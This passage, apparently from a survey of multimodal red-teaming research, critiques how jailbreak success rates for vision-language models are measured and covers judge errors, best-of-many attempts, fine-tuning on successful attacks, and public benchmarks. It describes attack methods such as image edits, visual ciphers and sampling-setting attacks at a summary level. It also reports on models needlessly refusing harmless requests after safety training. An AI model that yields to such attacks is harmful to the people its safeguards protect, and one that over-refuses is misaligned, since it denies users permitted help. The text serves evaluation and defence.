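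In another experiment, Li and colleagues used an idea that TreeTeaming had found to edit the images from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, another image-based set. FigStep's success rate rose from 3.40% to 87.50% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 51.46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The edit applied only to the images, and they mention no change to the text. If the text stayed the same, editing the images alone was enough to match TreeTeaming's full search on GPT-4o.

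That would count against the claim that these methods work because they vary image and text jointly, but I would want to see it repeated. A rate of 87.50% isn't possible on 500 questions, so the edited pictures may have been tested with a different set of requests from the originals. The paper also doesn't give the number of attempts for the edited version.

Azulay and colleagues designed a cleaner control for one of their attacks, a visual cipher. The text version split the request in the same way and used the same kind of decoy entries and the same prompting approach, so only the presentation differed. This isolates the effect of moving a request from words into pictures, but it doesn't measure what a tester gains by varying both the words and the pictures.

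### One attempt or the best of many

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate from one attempt isn't comparable with a rate based on the best of many attempts because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the two measure different things.

Their main example comes from the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers reported 89% success on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its text over 500 steps and then drew a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Because the 89% is based on the best-scored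 of 392 answers and the 31% on a single answer, the gap between them can't show which attack is better.

A fairer comparison gives a simple baseline the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of 17 attacks that had collected only one answer to each unaltered request. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, 31% of those requests succeeded. Blind retries by Chouldechova and colleagues raised this to 83%, close to the best attack's 88%, so most of that attack's apparent advantage over the baseline could have come from the extra attempts.

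Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a baseline that gets as many attempts as their attack. Running one on TRUST-VLM's open target models would require turning on random sampling or using the stronger baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues suggest, which randomly changes the prompt on each attempt. Direct requests succeeded 15% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 in Li and colleagues' tests, and nobody has reported how far that would rise with 51 varied attempts.

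High success rates can also come from requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from the study of 17 attacks. Answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. SafeBench, which supplied TreeTeaming's 500 questions, includes 150 on legal, financial and health advice. A careful answer to some of those may be what the developer wants, so a tester should define what counts as a violation before counting successes.

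### What judge errors do to a comparison

If α is the true success rate on single attempts, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × α) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two target models that each produce harmful answers half the time. The judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet its labels put the average attack success rate at 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. The first model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

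A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

α = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the first model, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, the true rate. The correction needs separate error rates for each model and each attack method, but Li and colleagues report only an overall figure. Their judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with the majority view of three people on 91% of 200 answers. They also rescored TreeTeaming with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got similar results, but they didn't rescore the methods they compared it with.

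Judging errors vary between attack methods. Attacks that end in strings of gibberish can produce confused answers, which common judges tend to flag as harmful. FERRET's human ratings showed that automatic scoring overcounted successes for single messages and undercounted them for conversations.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, makes a perfectly safe model appear to fail in 64% of 51-attempt tests, and the rule for combining judges can raise or lower that figure. TRUST-VLM counts a success if either of its two judges flags the answer, while Azulay and colleagues take the majority verdict of three and choose the less harmful rating in a tie. The table shows how often the safe model would appear to fail under each rule, if every judge had the same 2% error rate and the judges erred independently:

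| Attempts | One judge | Either of two judges | Majority of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 55% | 2% |
| 51 | 64% | 87% | 6% |

Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would be smaller. A majority rule can also miss harmful answers that only one judge recognises. Two of the three judges on Azulay and colleagues' panel were also among the six target models, which is a separate weakness. The main text of TRUST-VLM reports no check of its judges against human labels, so the share of false alarms in its 95% is unknown.

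Judges can also agree that an answer is harmful without noticing that it is wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge that splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether the steps work in that order. They applied it to multi-step answers that four text-only benchmarks had labelled as successful attacks. It rejected 26 of 51 in one benchmark, 17 of 49 in another, 15 of 68 in a third and none of 77 in the fourth.

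These disagreements don't prove that the original labels were wrong, because the new judge also makes many mistakes. When Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information while appearing helpful, it accepted 42% of them, compared with 57% to 96% for the five other judging methods. Wu and colleagues also point out that a developer may want a refusal even when the harmful answer would be useless. Both definitions of success are reasonable, but a paper that counts every failure to refuse will report a higher success rate than one that counts only working instructions.

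### Results on newer models

The models in these comparisons are old. Chen and colleagues' targets date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest in Li and colleagues' tests are the Qwen3-VL models from 2025. The target's age affects the success rate. TreeTeaming succeeded on 99.0% of questions with the original Qwen-VL, 96.4% with Qwen2-VL and 98.0% with the small Qwen2.5-VL, but only 78.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B. A 95% success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore weak evidence of how often the same method would succeed on a model that a developer is about to release.

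Azulay and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their visual attacks still worked on some of them. But they allowed five attempts, and for their riddle attack they tried every combination of candidate riddles and reported the best. Weaknesses therefore remain, but these results don't measure how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

Success rates for joint methods aren't always directly comparable, even when the methods are tested on the same model. On GPT-5, Zhao and colleagues' HACA succeeded on 97.7% of requests, and Zhang and colleagues' MM-Plan on 13.8%. HACA started from written requests, while MM-Plan's answers had to use details from a real image. HACA may well be the stronger attack, but the 84-point gap is also partly due to these very different tests.

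### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Suppose two teams want to know whose method is better at getting the kitchen assistant to give away dessert recipes. They would need to agree on the following:

- Both teams use the same list of desserts, fixed before either starts. Someone checks that answering each request would break the rule. If the list has categories, such as baked and frozen desserts, both teams give them the same weight.
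- Both test the same version of the assistant, with the same instructions, filters and sampling settings. A hosted model can change without notice, so they run the tests at about the same time.
- Both get the same number of queries to the assistant, including any they use for training or for searching for strategies. They report success after one, five, 10 and 50 attempts, so that a reader can see whether a method starts better or only catches up through retries.
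- The same judge rates all the answers under the same rule, without knowing which method produced them. People check a sample from each method, because the judge may be more lenient with one than with the other.
- A simple baseline sends the direct request, with random variations, as many times as the two methods are allowed to try.
- Each team repeats its whole search several times. A single lucky strategy can affect hundreds of test cases, so a large number of desserts doesn't make up for having only one run.
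- The teams compare diversity only among successful test cases, using equally large samples and the same measure.

If a team also claims that its method works because it varies image and text together, it needs to run the method twice more, once with the image fixed and once with the text fixed, with the full number of attempts each time.

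## What do developers do with the test cases that succeed?

Developers can use successful test cases as training data. They pair each one with the answer the model should have given, then train the model further on those pairs. In two experiments on VLMs, this made the models safer. In one of them, the researchers attacked the model again after this training, using a method that adapts to its target, and still got many harmful answers.

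### From a failure to a repair

Suppose the judge says that 300 test cases got a dessert recipe out of the kitchen assistant. The developer can turn them into a repair in five steps:

1. Someone reads the answers and removes any that the judge flagged by mistake. If 60 of the 300 contain no recipe, leaving them in would mean that a fifth of the training examples teach the assistant to change answers that were already fine.
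2. The developer groups similar failures. Perhaps 200 of the remaining 240 show a dish half covered by a cloth. Keeping only some of these stops one trick from dominating the training.
3. A person or another model writes a safe answer for each case. This can be a plain refusal, or the assistant can decline to give the recipe and explain how to store the crumble.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model, adjusting its weights to lower −log P(safe answer | image, text). This makes the safe answer more likely for that pair. As in ordinary safety training, the developer mixes in harmless requests with normal answers.
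5. The developer tests the model on cases it hasn't seen. If a random split decides which cases to hold back, near copies will end up in both the training and the test data. Holding back every picture with a cloth is a harder test, because it shows whether the repair extends to a trick that was missing from the training.

Chen and colleagues propose fine-tuning on the cases that TRUST-VLM finds. They also propose neuron-level repair, which changes only the units that contribute most to the harmful answers. Changing fewer units should disturb the model's other abilities less, although those abilities may depend on some of the same units. The two experiments below, by other teams, use fine-tuning.

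### Fine-tuning on RTVLM

RTVLM, the dataset from *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, has 5,200 image-text pairs in ten subtasks. Many don't ask for anything harmful. The largest group, with 2,000 pairs, tests whether a model treats people of different races and genders fairly. Another 1,800 test whether it can be misled, for example by a question about someone's citizenship paired with the wrong country's flag. The remaining pairs cover safety (1,000) and privacy (400).

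The team took 400 pairs from each of these four areas and used answers from GPT-4V, which scored best on RTVLM. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the 1,600 examples using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. This took about half an hour on one GPU. They repeated the training on a version of LLaVA-1.5 already trained on ShareGPT4V, a set of pictures with descriptions by GPT-4V.

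| Model | RTVLM test set (out of 10) | MM-Hallu | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.27 | 2.30 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained on RTVLM | 6.88 | 2.55 | 66.8 |
| ShareGPT4V version | 6.25 | 2.28 | 71.9 |
| ShareGPT4V version, trained on RTVLM | 6.81 | 2.59 | 71.2 |

MM-Hallu measures how well a model avoids inventing things that aren't in the picture, and MMBench measures ordinary ability. For the first model, the score rose by 10% on the RTVLM test set and by 11% on MM-Hallu (the paper's abstract gives 13%). Ordinary ability hardly declined in either case. Two other versions of LLaVA, both given general alignment training, scored slightly lower on the RTVLM test set than plain LLaVA-1.5. The team concludes that such training neglects the situations in RTVLM.

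The gain in safety is harder to judge. GPT-4V wrote the training answers and scored most of the test, so a model that only learned to sound like GPT-4V may have scored higher for it. GPT-4V's own answers scored 8.21, so the training closed about a third of the gap to GPT-4V. The test set has only 100 pairs, drawn from the same dataset as the training examples. The team says that the two sets don't overlap. If so, the test set should contain no privacy pairs, because RTVLM has only 400 and the training used all of them.

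The paper gives one combined test score for all the subtasks, so a reader can't tell whether the model became better at refusing harmful requests or at ignoring the wrong flag. The team also didn't run a new attack on the trained model.

### Fine-tuning on ARMS-Bench

Chen, Liu and colleagues built ARMS-Bench from the successful test cases of ARMS, their agent that combines prepared attack strategies. The set has 30,000 cases in 51 risk categories, collected by attacking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To keep it varied, they balanced the categories, grouped the cases in each category by meaning, and sampled evenly from the groups. Other VLMs then wrote refusals that explain which policy each request breaks and why.

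This procedure balances the subjects but not the strategies. Three of the 17 strategies account for 55% of the cases, and the rarest three account for 62 cases in total. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about four cases from the rarest three.

The team fine-tuned InternVL3-38B, an open model with 38 billion parameters, on only 2,000 of the cases mixed with 4,000 harmless examples. They trained a second copy on 2,000 cases from JailbreakV with the same harmless examples, and a third copy on the harmless examples alone. They then attacked each copy with ARMS, with the text-only method X-Teaming, and with SI-Attack, which shuffles the text and the picture.

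| Training | ARMS | X-Teaming | SI-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| Harmless examples only | 95.0% | 80.8% | 66.5% |
| With JailbreakV | 98.0% | 86.5% | 20.6% |
| With ARMS-Bench | 69.6% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

These figures are average harm scores on requests from the StrongReject benchmark. Training on JailbreakV made SI-Attack much less effective but gave no real protection against the other two methods, which is consistent with the training having fixed only a single pattern. It may have helped against SI-Attack because the SI-Attack inputs in this experiment started as pictures with writing in them, and some of the JailbreakV cases also put the request into the picture.

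Training on ARMS-Bench weakened all three attacks. The result for X-Teaming is the most convincing because that method was not used to produce the training data. Similarly, He et al. found that the more successful attacks on text-only agents gave worse training data, apparently because those attacks reused a few strategies.

Variety may not explain all of the difference between the two datasets. The JailbreakV cases were paired with standard refusals, while the ARMS-Bench cases were paired with refusals that included explanations and used with an extra technique meant to make the training carry over to other attacks. Pairing both sets with the same kind of refusal would show how much the variety of the attacks contributed.

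The effect on ordinary ability was small but not zero:

| Training | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless examples only | 64.9% | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| With JailbreakV | 60.0% | 39.7% | 69.0% |
| With ARMS-Bench | 64.5% | 40.5% | 71.7% |

MMMU and MMMU-Pro contain questions from many academic subjects, and MathVista tests mathematics with pictures. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite MMMU and MathVista when they say that the training preserved or even improved general ability, but they don't mention that the MMMU-Pro score fell by 3.5 points. The fairest comparison is with the copy trained on harmless examples alone, because it separates the effect of the safety data from the effect of extra training. Compared with that copy, training on ARMS-Bench lowered all three scores by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and training on JailbreakV lowered them by 3.2 to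 4.9 points.

### Does the repair hold against a new attack?

ARMS adapts its attacks to the target model, so running it on the repaired model tests that model against newly adapted attacks. The average harm score of 69.6% means that an attacker with up to 30 turns per request could still easily break the model.

The repair looks stronger on a second set of requests, based on the EU AI Act. The share that succeeded fell from 87.7% to 29.2%, which fits a drop from 57 to 19 requests out of 65. But only answers scored five out of five for harm counted as successes. In a separate test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting fours as well raised ARMS's success rate from 77% to 94%. Some of the 38 requests that no longer succeeded may therefore have drawn answers that were only slightly less harmful. ARMS-Bench also has its own section on the EU AI Act, so the training covered the same rules as the test.

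Rerunning stored test cases takes less work than a new search, but it can make a model look much safer than it is. Chen, Liu and colleagues selected 1,020 cases from ARMS-Bench as a static benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.5% of the cases based on a list of web security risks from the organization OWASP. When ARMS attacked the same model directly, with requests based on the same list, it succeeded 96% of the time. Not all of that gap is due to adaptation, because the requests differed and ARMS could try repeatedly. Still, a developer who reran only the stored cases would have missed many failures that a determined attacker could find.

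### Needless refusals

A model can pass every safety test by refusing everything. Neither fine-tuning experiment reports how often the trained model refused harmless requests. The ability benchmarks don't show this either, because a geometry question doesn't resemble an attack. SI-Attack's 0% could mean that the model learned to recognise harmful requests in shuffled inputs, or that it now refuses anything shuffled.

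After training on hundreds of crumble pictures, the kitchen assistant might refuse to explain how to make apple sauce for roast pork. The developer can check for this by pairing each test case with a harmless one that has a similar picture and wording, then counting the refusals in both sets.

*VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026) measured how the two kinds of error trade off in Gemini 1.5. Reframing the task in the instructions reduced the rate of wrongly blocked borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it also reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%.

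The value of that trade-off depends on who uses the model. Suppose it receives 1,000 borderline requests and ten unsafe ones. The new instructions would prevent 520 needless refusals and let through about four more unsafe requests. That would be easy to accept if the requests were about recipes, but it might be unacceptable if they were about weapons. The new instructions apparently made the model more willing to answer in general, but not much better at telling borderline requests from unsafe ones. A good repair has to improve that distinction, so that reducing one kind of error doesn't increase the other.

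Catching unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones is harder in conversations. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses matched safe and unsafe dialogues to test 15 models that take images and text. The models tended either to miss risks that built up gradually or to refuse harmless dialogues. Five separate safety filters reduced some of the failures but didn't solve the problem.

### How Amazon uses FLIRT

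*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes red-teaming as part of a continuous loop of testing and training. Amazon's staff developed more than 300 attack techniques, some of which combine images and text, and an outside company, ActiveFence, wrote over 9,700 test prompts. To repeat such tests with fewer resources, Amazon adapted FLIRT, which feeds successful prompts back to the attacker model as examples.

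The adapted version starts with prompts that people have identified as likely to break one of Amazon's rules, with a separate set for each area of risk. Amazon runs the loop over several turns of conversation, in several languages, and with different types of input and output, whereas the original FLIRT experiments used single text prompts.

Amazon also uses the loop to look for needless refusals. It doesn't explain how, but the obvious way is to have the attacker model write harmless requests and to count each refusal as a success. The refused requests would then become examples for the next round. For the kitchen assistant, the attacker model might start from a refused question about apple sauce and write one about fruit salad that the assistant also refuses.

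When testing exposes a weak area, Amazon collects examples with a similar meaning for later rounds of training. This should fix more of the weakness than training only on the prompts that exposed it, if the new examples also vary in strategy. Amazon also expands its internal benchmarks to catch old weaknesses that return. Separate moderation models check the inputs and outputs, and Amazon says these let it respond to new threats faster than retraining would.

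The report gives no success or refusal rates for the automated tests. It shows that a large developer uses this kind of loop on models that take images, but not how many weaknesses the loop found or how many repairs lasted.

### Shared tests from MLCommons

Outside tests make it easier to compare developers. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, publishes a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark covered 39 text models and five VLMs, and MLCommons tested the VLMs with 400 image-text prompts. The main result for each model is its resilience gap:

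resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

A model that answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

The newer version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), leaves out images and tests eight open-weight models with single text prompts. It starts from 264 harmful requests and reports results for 11 attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of about 7.6 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if every model counts equally, it must have averaged about zero for the five larger ones.

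Three of those five models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the judge, and confusion about the meaning of the altered prompts. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. Putting harmless requests through the same 11 attacks would help to separate these explanations, because a model that answers a harmless request when it is plain but refuses it when it is disguised is reacting to the disguise.

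MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train on them. Secrecy matters more as developers turn test cases into training data, because a model trained on the test prompts can score well without being any safer against other attacks. MLCommons still describes its work on images as research. In *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), it planned a first release, in summer 2026, of a benchmark with images and text from different cultures.
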